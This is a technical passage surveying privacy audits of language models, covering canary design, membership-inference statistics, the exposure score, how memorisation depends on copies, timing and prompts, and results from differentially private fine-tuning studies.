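Detecting weak memorisation requires both groups to be large. An AUC of 0.55 is two standard errors above guessing when each group has about 270 canaries. Even with groups that large, a test with a true AUC of 0.55 would fall below the two-standard-error threshold half the time.

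A large pool of canaries can take up little of the training data. Panda and colleagues used 1,000 canaries, each an ordinary text with one secret token added. The secrets made up 0.0027% of the 36 million tokens in the fine-tuning data.

The formula applies only when there is no memorisation, so a tester can use it to check whether a result could be due to chance. The bootstrap is better for computing an interval around a result that clearly isn't.

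The TPR at an FPR of 1% needs more held-out canaries than the AUC does, because it depends on the few that score highest. With 30 held-out canaries, a single false positive is already an FPR of 3.3%. With 100, the tester can allow one, but the count is very unreliable, because a true FPR of 3% would still produce no false positives about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 held-out canaries with no false positives. With ten false positives among 1,000, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

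These figures assume the tester chose the threshold in advance. Trying many thresholds on the same canaries and keeping the best result makes leakage look worse than it is. Mitchell and colleagues report the strongest result over many thresholds, but they only consider thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side, because noise dominates at the extremes.

### Variation between training runs

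A bootstrap over canaries shows how much the result might change with different canaries, but not how much it might change with another training run. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on clinical notes three times, changing only the random seed. The AUCs of the best attack were 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827, although the bootstrap error of each was about 0.002.

All five attacks in the comparison shifted by a similar amount, and their order stayed the same, so one run may be enough to rank attacks on the same model. It is much weaker evidence for ranking fine-tuning methods, because each method needs its own run. If LoRA had an AUC of 0.83 and full fine-tuning had 0.88, the seed could account for the whole gap.

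Results for single examples are even less stable. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the probability of correctly identifying a training example varied between training runs with an average standard deviation of 0.143, enough to turn many correct guesses into wrong ones. Examples from late in training were also easier to identify, so a tester who appended all the canaries to the end of the dataset would overstate the leakage.

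### Comparing methods at equal performance

A model that has barely trained leaks almost nothing, and leakage tends to rise with training. Duan and colleagues found that attacks became steadily more successful as models made more passes over the same data. Suppose a tester fine-tunes one model with LoRA at too low a learning rate and another in full at a good one. The LoRA model will probably leak less, but it will also be worse at its task, and a few more passes might remove both differences. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each method's hyperparameters separately and training until the models perform about equally well on ordinary unseen examples.

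This is especially important in differentially private training, because clipping and noise slow learning. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with clipping, both without noise and with a very small amount. The model took about 1,200 steps without noise and 2,700 with it to match the held-out loss of ordinary training.

They also compared the two at about 1,350 steps, where the noise seemed to help a great deal. It brought leakage below their level of concern (a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%) for all but a few types of canary. But the noisy model had done only half the training it needed to catch up, so some of the apparent protection may have come from learning less. A tester could get that part of the protection without noise by stopping ordinary training early.

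Comparing models with unequal performance can also make DP-SGD look worse than it is. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied five methods that might protect image classifiers without a formal guarantee. Earlier evaluations of these methods either omitted DP-SGD or compared against DP-SGD models with at most 80% accuracy. Such weak models made it look as though a formal privacy guarantee required a large loss of accuracy.

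Aerni and colleagues tuned every method to reach at least 88% accuracy and reduced the noise in DP-SGD until it reached 91%. At that setting ε was above 10⁸, so the privacy guarantee was meaningless. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, attacks on other methods of similar accuracy had a true-positive rate at least 5.5 times as high as attacks on DP-SGD.

### The most vulnerable example

The main argument of Aerni and colleagues concerns whose privacy a test measures. They describe a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one person's record and publishes whether that record was in the training data, while revealing nothing about anyone else's. For a dataset D, a membership test over all the records then satisfies, on average over random splits,

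TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

If a defence names one person in a dataset of 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points. The defence passes any test that averages over the dataset, and adding more records makes it look even better, but the person it names has no privacy. Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate does not solve this, because that rate is also calculated over all the records.

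The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran the LiRA attack, using some of the classifiers as comparison models.

The attack had a true positive rate (TPR) of 4% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% when both were measured across the whole dataset, as is usual. For the most vulnerable image, the TPR was 99.9% at the same FPR. The rates for each image were measured across thousands of models trained on it and thousands trained without it. The most vulnerable images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

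Almost nobody can train 20,000 models to find the most exposed example, but planting canaries that resemble it requires far fewer models. In one study, researchers gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained 64 models, with each canary in the training data of a random half of them. Guessing whether each model trained on each canary gives 32,000 guesses. In 16,000 of these, the model had not trained on the canary, so a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. A single image tested over 64 models would give only 32 such cases, too few to measure any FPR below about 3%.

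The results for the mislabelled canaries closely matched those for the most vulnerable real image. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images worked less well, with a combined TPR of 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few.

Wrong labels work well as canaries partly because they are random, so a model cannot work them out from other examples and has to memorise each one. Many pictures of boats on land would make poor canaries, because the model would learn that boats can be on land and each picture would stop being unusual. Canaries in the same training run can also interfere with one another in other ways, which matters most for audits that use only one run.

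A wrong label is useful only if labels strongly influence training. One of the five methods first trains most of the network on images alone, then uses the labels to train a single final layer. Its models gave the planted wrong label for only 1.3% of the mislabelled training images, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. They had learned what the images showed, and the false labels had almost no effect.

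When Aerni and colleagues planted photographs from a different collection and directly attacked the part of the network trained on images, the TPR was as high as 65%. A tester who used only mislabelled canaries might have concluded that the method was safe. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews without their ratings could memorise a whole review, and a canary with a flipped rating would not reveal this.

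The choice of canary also changed which methods looked safest. One method, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked the most private of the five when measured across the dataset. On mislabelled canaries, its TPR was 72.2%, the second worst. The final model learned the labels for its synthetic images from another model that had trained on the private data.

These experiments all used image classifiers trained from scratch. They are good reason to try mislabelled canaries on a fine-tuned text classifier, but they do not show that a mislabelled review is as exposed as the most exposed real review.

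### Worst case and average

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that testers choose strong canaries because they are easy to detect, so the results may be a poor measure of the risk to real data. They reply that attacks will improve, and that testing on easy targets leaves a safety margin. How exposed strange texts are to current attacks may indicate how exposed ordinary texts will be to better ones.

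Aerni and colleagues give a more fundamental reply, which is that privacy is owed to each person, so the test should look at whoever is worst off. Someone whose medical record leaks is not helped by learning that only 0.1% of the other records leaked. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled canaries were also about as exposed as a real image in the dataset, which is some evidence against the charge that they are unrealistic.

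The argument about individuals seems right, but a canary result does not show how many people are at risk, because the 99.9% describes one image out of 50,000. A hospital deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk to its most exposed patient. If the model is already public and the hospital wants to estimate how many patients an attacker could identify, it also needs to know the average risk.

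A tester can measure memorisation of both ordinary examples and strong canaries by adding ordinary examples to the test, randomly choosing which to plant and which to hold out, and reporting their results separately from those of the strong canaries. Mitchell and colleagues included real Enron emails among their canary types. In their runs with a little noise, the real emails stayed below the level of concern, as did random tokens and every other older type of canary. Only their high-temperature synthetic emails exceeded it, so a test on ordinary emails alone would have missed the leak.

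## Planted secrets scored by exposure

Exposure converts the rank of a planted secret among all its possible alternatives into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the secret is a six-digit number, so there are a million possibilities.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 62,500 | 4.0 bits |
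| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit of exposure means the rank has halved. Carlini and colleagues derived the score from how much a model reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. Without the model, the attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average. With it, the attacker can try the numbers from most to least probable. If the true number has rank 1,000, this takes 1,000 guesses, which is 500 times fewer, or a reduction of about 9 bits. Exposure is one bit higher because they dropped a constant to simplify the formula.

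### Estimating the rank

Scoring every alternative is easy for a four-digit code but impractical for longer secrets. Carlini and colleagues calculated that scoring every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor, so they proposed two ways to estimate exposure.

One way to estimate exposure is to score a random sample of candidates and find the share that are at least as probable as the true secret. The estimated exposure is −log₂ of that share. If 40 of 10,000 sampled candidates are at least as probable, the share is 0.4% and the exposure is about 8 bits. This method works badly for highly exposed secrets, which matter most. If none of the 10,000 is at least as probable as the true secret, the tester can be 95% confident only that the exposure is above 11.7 bits.

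The other method fits a curve to the sampled scores and calculates how much of it lies beyond the true secret's score. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. It closely matched the scores of all one billion nine-digit numbers in one of their models. The fitted estimate has no upper limit, so it can exceed the true maximum. For nine-digit secrets, whose true maximum is 29.9 bits, they report estimates of 35 to 38 bits for four recurrent networks. They consider this useful because it distinguishes a secret that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. But the estimate depends on the curve being right in its extreme tail, where a sample contains few or no candidates to check it against.

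### The baseline for an unmemorised secret

If the model has not memorised a secret, every rank is equally likely. Half of such secrets rank in the top half of the list, so the median exposure is 1 bit. Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that the mean is higher, at 1/ln 2 or about 1.44 bits. The logarithm gives extra weight to the few secrets that rank near the top by luck. Jagielski prefers to report the median, which outliers affect less.

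The chance that an unmemorised secret has an exposure of at least t bits is 2⁻ᵗ. About a quarter of these secrets reach 2 bits, and about one in 1,000 reaches 10. A single canary therefore needs an exposure of about 4.3 bits to be significant at the usual 5% level. Among 64 unmemorised canaries, the highest exposure will typically be about 6.5 bits, so a tester who reports only the most exposed canary can make a model seem to have memorised it when it hasn't.

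Jagielski also connects exposure to membership inference, using a version of the score that ranks each planted canary among held-out canaries. Suppose the median exposure of the planted canaries is 4 bits. A test with its threshold at that level flags half of the planted canaries and one in 16 of the held-out ones, so its TPR is 50% at an FPR of 6.25%. Ignoring δ, the inequality between TPR and FPR then implies that ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. In general,

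ε ≥ ln 2 · (median exposure − 1).

For a canary planted k times, the tester has to divide this by k, and any real audit must also allow for sampling error.

### *The Secret Sharer*

Carlini and colleagues introduced exposure in 2018 and published the final version of their paper in 2019. They trained small recurrent networks from scratch, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has confirmed or qualified several of their findings.

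In the main experiment, the researchers added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on the text. The trained network assigned the planted number the highest probability of all billion possibilities. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

Memorisation began early in training. In a run on a tenth of the news data, exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. In another run, on a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on unseen text was lowest. Stopping at the best test loss, a standard precaution against overfitting, would therefore have kept the model with the most memorisation. Weight decay and dropout, which are also common precautions, did not reduce exposure either. With 200 units per layer, increasing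 the batch size from 16 to 128 examples raised exposure from 9.0 to 32.5 bits, although the models performed almost equally well.

To check whether high exposure meant real risk, Carlini and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the most probable secret without scoring every candidate. It always recovered the nine-digit number when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. The maximum exact exposure is about 30 bits, so in practice the search succeeded only once the secret ranked first.

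They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, whose model was trained on emails from millions of users. The researchers planted canaries of five or seven random words between one and 10,000 times, and assumed an attacker knew the first two and last two words. Rare canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised it to only about 10 bits, which puts a phrase in the top thousandth of the candidates. A seven-word canary has three unknown words, so a vocabulary of tens of thousands gives more than a trillion candidates, and about a billion or more would still rank ahead of the canary. The training data contained billions of other word sequences, which probably explains why Smart Compose memorised so much less than the small networks.

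### Copies needed during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than that, and the same email address or phone number may appear in them many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how many times such a detail must appear before a model reveals it. They took 800 records containing an email address or phone number, cut each one off just before that detail, and trained the model to supply it. They planted 200 of these canaries once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. They added the resulting 8,450 training examples to 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, and held out another 1,000 canaries.

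They fine-tuned four models with LoRA for three passes over the data, so a canary with 50 copies appeared 150 times during training. The table shows how often the model's most likely continuation contained the planted detail, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
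| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column contains different canaries, so those in some columns might have been easier to extract than those in others. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 canaries at five frequencies in Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

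The differences between models are less certain, because all four were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen to suit each model, extraction at ten copies was 69% for LLaMA, 94% for both Gemma models and 96% for VaultGemma, up from 0% for VaultGemma in the first set. Gemma-3 and VaultGemma also did better on all three ordinary tasks with these settings. Weak training therefore probably explains much of their apparent resistance in the table.

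Exposure was a poor guide to which canaries the models would reproduce. In the second set of runs, LLaMA's mean exposure was only 2.5 bits out of a possible 10, although it reproduced 94% of the canaries with 50 copies. The mean appears to include canaries with few copies, which would explain part of the gap. But in the first set, when a canary that the model reproduced was compared with one that it didn't, the reproduced canary had the higher exposure only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

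This result depends on how Noor and colleagues calculated exposure. Like Jagielski, they ranked each canary among held-out canaries, each with its own surrounding text, so a memorised phone number in an awkward sentence can have a higher loss than an unseen number in an easy one. They also ranked every canary against the same list, which makes their exposure score the loss on a different scale, and the loss alone predicted extraction equally well. The original definition keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the secret. The 69% is therefore evidence against comparing losses across different texts, but it doesn't show how well the original score would have done.

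### Secrets already in the prompt

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and responses. It usually masks the prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to predict only the response but can still use the whole prompt to do so. Schwarzschild and colleagues masked the prompt in all their runs and always put the secret code in the response, but they varied whether the prompt also contained it. In the email about Noel Adler's workshop, for example, the code 2893 could be either visible or blacked out in the draft.

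They ran the comparison on email rewriting and on three tasks where fine-tuning clearly improved the model: answering questions about financial tables, classifying banking queries, and operating a computer from screenshots. They always hid the code at test time.

| Model and task | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, financial questions | 0.87 after 512 copies | 13.29 after 32 copies | 13.29 |
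| GPT-OSS-20B, banking queries | 1.18 after 64 copies | 13.29 after 16 copies | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 copies | 14.29 after 4 copies | 14.29 |

Models trained with the code in the prompt had exposures close to the baseline median of 1 bit, even after training on hundreds of copies. They had learned to copy the code from the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with a new code, the two text models always produced the new one, and the screenshot model did so 91% of the time. Exposure probably stayed low because copying already makes the code easy to predict, which leaves little error for memorisation to reduce.

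Disguising the code gave results in between, and the model tended to memorise the code more when it was harder to work out from the prompt. In the screenshot task, with four copies of each canary, moving every letter and digit one place forward gave a median exposure of 1.62 bits. Moving them four places gave 3.05 bits, and moving them four places and reversing their order gave 8.76 bits.

A test with the code hidden can still miss some memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models on emails in which the prompt gave the code in binary. After 64 copies, both models recovered all 64 codes when the prompt included the binary version and none when it did not. Both failed on all 256 new binary codes, although they usually got the first digit right, so they had probably memorised much of the link between each binary string and its code instead of learning to decode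 it. An attacker who had the binary string could exploit that link, but the exposure score would not reveal it.

A canary's code should therefore appear in the input only if the real secrets do. Canaries with codes hidden from the input will overstate the risk if a company trains a model to copy order numbers from customers' emails into its replies, whereas canaries with visible codes will understate it if staff looked up account numbers elsewhere and added them to the replies.

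### Timing and neighbouring canaries

The same number of copies can produce very different exposures depending on when they appear in training. With eight copies of each canary in the banking task and a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 bits when all copies appeared in the first fifth of training, 8.74 in the middle fifth and 13.29 in the last. Many real runs gradually reduce the learning rate, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues did this, the order reversed: 8.76 bits for early copies, 8.16 for middle ones and 1.32 for late ones. Less training follows late examples, so they are less likely to be overwritten, but they hardly change the model if the learning rate has fallen almost to zero by then.

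A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the run. Canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary in the run had four copies. In runs that also contained canaries with 16, 32 and 64 copies, the median rose to the maximum of 13.29 bits. These mixed runs contained about seven times as many canary examples in total, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repeating the other canaries more often from the effect of having more canary examples overall.

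A more careful experiment with Qwen3-4B kept the number of canaries fixed. The researchers planted two groups of 64 canaries, with eight copies of each canary, and changed only whether the second group finished shortly before or shortly after the first. Finishing the second group earlier raised the exposure of 86% of the canaries in the first group, by a median of 4.77 bits. Perhaps training on the earlier canaries makes the model memorise similar codes more readily. If so, seeing the format is not enough to cause this effect, because 512 different canaries that appeared once each produced no increase, although the researchers tried this in only one run.

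Planting canaries at many frequencies in a single run saves training several models, but these results suggest that it can exaggerate memorisation at the low frequencies. Noor and colleagues mixed all six frequencies in their main runs, so their figures for few copies may be somewhat too high. The check with the same 50 canaries gave 36% extraction at five copies, compared with 47% in the main runs, but similar rates at ten or more.

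### Do real personal details behave like planted secrets?

*TRAP*, the September 2026 paper that treats memorisation scores and attacks as one family, also studies sensitive details that nobody planted. Its main dataset is about 6,500 student essays in which annotators marked names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Before releasing the essays, the curators replaced these details with invented values of the same type, but the surrounding text is real.

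Real details have no natural list of equally likely alternatives, so *TRAP* introduces a measure that does without one. The researchers split the data randomly into two halves and train one model on each half in the same way. For a detail x in the first half, the target reference advantage (TRA) is

TRA(x) = average over the tokens of x of [log p₁(token) − log p₂(token)],

where p₁ is the probability under the model that trained on x and p₂ the probability under the other. If the first model gives each token of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the second gives 0.1, the TRA is ln 5, or about 1.6. Anything that both halves teach, such as the usual format of a phone number, raises both probabilities and largely cancels out. Averaged over many random splits, TRA equals counterfactual memorisation measured in log-probability. It needs two models rather than the 400 that Zhang and colleagues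 trained, but the result from a single pair is noisy.

The researchers also built two datasets with planted details. One contains invented job applications, and the other real medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. They fine-tuned models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used TRA, exposure and two other scores to separate details in the training data from unseen ones.

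Memorisation kept rising long after the loss on validation data (unseen examples used to decide when to stop training) had reached its minimum, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes. In 35 comparisons on the job applications, training past the minimum raised mean exposure from 2.36 to 3.60 bits, and exposure rose in 33 of them. The maximum possible exposure was 6 bits because the lists had at most 64 candidates. Carlini and colleagues had seen exposure peak when validation loss reached its minimum, but their single canary already ranked first by then, so its exposure could not rise further.

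Smaller datasets led to more memorisation of each example. After prolonged training on 20 applicants, the model assigned secrets in its training data about 5,500 times the probability of comparable unseen secrets. With 2,198 applicants, the factor was 2.7. The number of passes could not explain most of this difference, because models trained on small datasets generally did not need more passes to reach their lowest validation loss.

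Higher learning rates also increased memorisation in 14 of 15 series of runs, even when the researchers compared models with the same training loss. They could not explain why. In the medical cases, the effect was much larger for the plain probability of the secret than for TRA, probably because a high learning rate makes a model more confident in general.

Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the lowest validation loss. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, and the least when it used a lower one. Anyone who claims that large models memorise more therefore needs to state the learning rate and the stopping rule.

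The closest comparison between real and planted details involves an applicant's "favourite number", four random digits that appear nowhere in the application. The researchers added 20 questions about these numbers to a training set of 2,000 examples, in which the other questions asked for details that the model could find in the text. Models trained on this mixture memorised the numbers far more than models trained on the 20 questions alone. The 20 questions alone offered nothing general to learn, so validation loss stopped improving after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept it improving for about ten passes, and the model had another chance to memorise the numbers on each pass.

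The same thing seems to happen in the essays. A student's phone number is as unpredictable as a favourite number, while the rest of the essay gives the model plenty to learn. Memorisation of the marked details rose from the start of training, before validation loss reached its minimum. When the target in the job-application task was a number the model could learn to calculate from the application, the model had memorised almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest.

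So models memorise real details, like planted secrets, when nothing else predicts them, which agrees with what Schwarzschild and colleagues found by hiding codes. *TRAP* did not plant random secrets in the essays and compare them directly with the real details, so it does not show that the two leak at the same rate. The essays set aside for testing also contained only 48 marked details, so the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04 when there is no memorisation.

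The two studies disagree about whether models memorise details that are visible in the prompt. In *TRAP*'s basic job-application task, the prompt contained the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address, and the loss covered only the response. When the application was removed at test time, memorisation stayed flat until validation loss reached its minimum, after which memorisation rose. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw almost no memorisation after 512 copies. One possible reason is that *TRAP* used smaller and older models, which may be worse at copying. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that has not yet learned to copy might memorise visible secrets. The studies also used different measures, and an attack that combines many small differences can detect memorisation that hardly changes a median rank. Whatever the reason, a model may still memorise a secret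 that is in the prompt.

### What exposure misses

Exposure depends on the list of candidates, so the same number of bits can correspond to different ranks. Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and looked for real secrets. They extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits but failed to extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits. The maximum for a nine-digit social security number is about 30 bits, so the estimate of 32 indicated that the number ranked first. The maximum for a 16-digit card number is about 53 bits, so more than 100,000 other numbers would rank ahead of one with an exposure of 36.

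A sampled list can also make a secret look more exposed than it is. The screenshot experiments ranked the true code against only 19,999 others, out of about 9 trillion possible codes. A code could rank first in that sample even if hundreds of millions of codes outside it would rank higher.

Even a secret that ranks first on the complete list may never appear in the model's output. Suppose a model gives 2893 a probability of 0.1% and every other four-digit code a lower one. The exposure is at its maximum of 13.3 bits, but someone sampling from the model would see the code only about once in 1,000 attempts. Always choosing the most likely next token may not produce it. In *The Secret Sharer*, the planted number began with 2, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so this method got the first digit wrong. An attacker can still find the number by searching the model's probabilities,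 but may not find it from the generated text alone.

Exposure also stops rising once a secret ranks first. Two canaries can both score 13.3 bits even if the model assigns one a probability of 0.1% and the other 99%. The fitted estimate and the probability itself can each distinguish them, and the probability also indicates how often the secret would appear in sampled text.

Finally, the score applies to one prompt. Even if a secret has low exposure after the original sentence, another prompt might still extract it, which is why Cooper and colleagues include the set of permitted prompts in their definition of an extraction procedure.

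## Planted secrets under differentially private fine-tuning

Differentially private training should keep exposure low, but at common privacy budgets the guarantee is too weak to establish how low, so researchers have to measure it. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams planted secrets in privately trained language models and found almost no memorisation. Their models were small by today's standards, and most of the teams tried only one budget. Later studies covered more budgets and larger models, and their results were more mixed. In 2026, Marek and colleagues still called the practical effectiveness of private fine-tuning unclear.

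### GPT-2 with and without privacy

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on E2E, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about restaurants with sentences describing them. They built their canaries from ten words drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Each canary began like a table in the data, with random words as the restaurant's name, type and area, and ended with a secret of about five random words. Five words drawn from ten give 10⁵ possible secrets, so the maximum exposure is about 17 bits. They planted canaries 1, 10 or 100 times and trained either with DP at ε = 3 or without DP.

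With ten copies of the secret, exposure was 17.2 bits without DP, so the secret could probably be extracted. At ε = 3, exposure was 1.3 bits, about the average for an unmemorised secret. GPT-2 still learned the task at this privacy budget. In the main experiments, it scored 61.5 at ε = 3 and 69.5 without DP on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions.

The ten copies make the result informative. For a secret planted once, ε = 3 limits the chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more to about 2%. Ten copies have a combined budget of 30, which permits full exposure, so the guarantee cannot explain the low score. But the experiment used only one private budget, so it does not show how exposure changes with ε.

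### Hundreds of copies

Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, tested much heavier repetition. They considered a company that retrains its text-prediction model on users' writing, where an attacker could plant an embarrassing sentence many times. They wrote 50 sentences, such as "To win the 2015 computer vision contest I faked results", each with a sensitive two-word ending. After training, they gave the model each sentence without its ending and checked whether the model's most likely continuation was the planted ending.

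They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, on Reddit posts. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch, and tried strong L2 regularisation on them, a standard way to reduce overfitting by penalising large weights. The table shows how many of the 50 endings each model produced, with LSTM figures for the largest size.

| Training examples containing each sentence | LSTM | LSTM, strong L2 | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, ε = 8 |
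|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 64 | 29 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 128 | 46 | 10 | 25 | – |
| 256 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 0 |

At ε = 8, the model produced none of the endings, even when the researchers counted a match in any of its four best continuations. Each of the 256 examples repeated the sentence four times, so the model had about 1,000 chances to learn it. The combined privacy budget for 256 records at ε = 8 is 2,048, which is too large for the formal guarantee to provide any protection.

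Strong L2 regularisation helped when there were fewer examples per sentence but failed at 256. The researchers tried only weaker penalties on DistilGPT2, and these did not help. With 64 examples per sentence, the model produced 39 to 47 endings with the penalty and 34 without it. They suggest that the penalty suits a pretrained model poorly because it pulls weights towards zero and away from their useful values. Automatically removing names, dates and numbers from the training data protected only two of the 50 sentences, because the secrets in the rest were expressed in ordinary words.

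Some of the settings used for private training reduce memorisation on their own. The DistilGPT2 runs in the table all used batches of 4,096 examples, which suit DP-SGD. In runs with batches of 64, a higher learning rate and longer examples, the model without DP produced 34 endings at 64 examples instead of 6. Comparing the private run with those runs would have exaggerated the effect of privacy, so the researchers were right to add controls with matching settings.

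### A keyboard model trained on users' phones

Google had already tested heavy repetition of planted secrets in a real product, although it trained the model from scratch instead of fine-tuning it. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) trained a next-word predictor with 1.3 million parameters for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They used federated learning, in which phones compute updates on their own data and send only the updates to a server. Each phone clipped its update before sending it. In each round, the server averaged 20,000 updates and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the most that one user could contribute.

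The canaries were sequences of five random Spanish words. The researchers created 189 simulated phones to carry 27 canaries, with 1, 4 or 16 phones sharing each canary and 1, 14 or 200 copies on each phone. The simulated phones were always available, so they took part in training 10 to 100 times as often as real ones. Even a canary with one copy on one phone appeared in training about 1,150 times in 2,000 rounds.

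Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the model did not memorise such phrases even after thousands of insertions, and that it predicted users' next words better than the model it replaced. But they could not state a value of ε, because the server could not verify how many phones were available or whether it sampled them uniformly. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of clipping and noise, but not about any particular privacy budget.

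Google later used a different algorithm to train models with a formal differential privacy (DP) guarantee. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), it deployed the first such production keyboard model, for Spanish, in February 2022. The guarantee covered everything that one user contributed, and a standard conversion gives an ε of about 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By 2023, Google required DP for all new Gboard language models trained with federated learning.

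### Secrets that a detector misses

Protecting whole examples can seem wasteful when only a few words in them are sensitive. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses selective differential privacy, which limits only the effect of changing the sensitive words. A detector first removes these words, and the model trains on the remaining text without noise, then on the original text with DP-SGD. The resulting ε is not comparable with an ordinary one, because the guarantee covers less of each example.

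To test the method, the researchers planted "My ID is 341752" ten times in the training data. In ordinary training, exposure began low and rose steeply with more passes over the data. With the new method, it stayed low if the detector recognised the number.

The researchers then deliberately made the detector miss the number, and exposure rose. The model had seen the number in the first stage, which adds no noise. The formal guarantee assumes that no sensitive words remain at that stage, so it no longer applied, whatever the ε of the second stage.

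Adding a little noise to the first stage kept exposure low even when the detector missed all ten copies of the secret. This is a realistic failure, because a detector that overlooks a secret once will probably overlook it every time. Applying ordinary DP-SGD to everything also kept exposure low, but the model then predicted text less well. The amount of noise in the first stage depends on an estimate of how much the detector misses, which can be very uncertain. In a set of customer-service dialogues, the 95% interval for the share of sensitive words the detector found ran from 63% to 97%.

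### Several budgets and four models

Li's and Downey's teams each tested one privacy budget. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) tested five, from ε = 0.5 to ε = 8, on four models. They turned hospital records into short texts and added ten secret IDs, each a random string of ten capital letters and digits. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, comparing several ways of setting the clipping and noise, including their own method, RLDP, in which a second model adjusts both during training.

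They sampled 4,000 strings from each model and compared every string with every planted ID rather than measuring exposure, so their results are not in bits. The simplest score is the number of distinct characters the two strings share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two random strings of ten letters and digits score about 0.14.

The table gives the average scores for fixed clipping and noise. It leaves out RLDP because that method also uses gradient measurements with no added noise, which its privacy accounting does not cover.

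| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.145 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The scores do not rise or fall consistently with ε. For Mistral-7B they mostly rise with ε here, but with PSAC, another clipping method, they fell from 0.167 at ε = 0.5 to 0.048 at ε = 8. Most scores are close to the value for random strings, and a model's preference for certain characters could explain the differences. A score well below 0.14 does not indicate better privacy, because it may only mean that the model repeated a few characters.

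Sequences of four characters are more informative because random strings rarely share one, so the score expected by chance is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Khadangi and colleagues describe these scores as noise, but Llama-3.2-3B scored 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ at all five budgets, about 20 times the score expected by chance. One exact copy of an ID among the 4,000 samples would score 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the model might have leaked an ID once or twice. It might instead have repeatedly written a string that happened to resemble an ID. Held-out IDs or a model trained without DP would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the study had neither.

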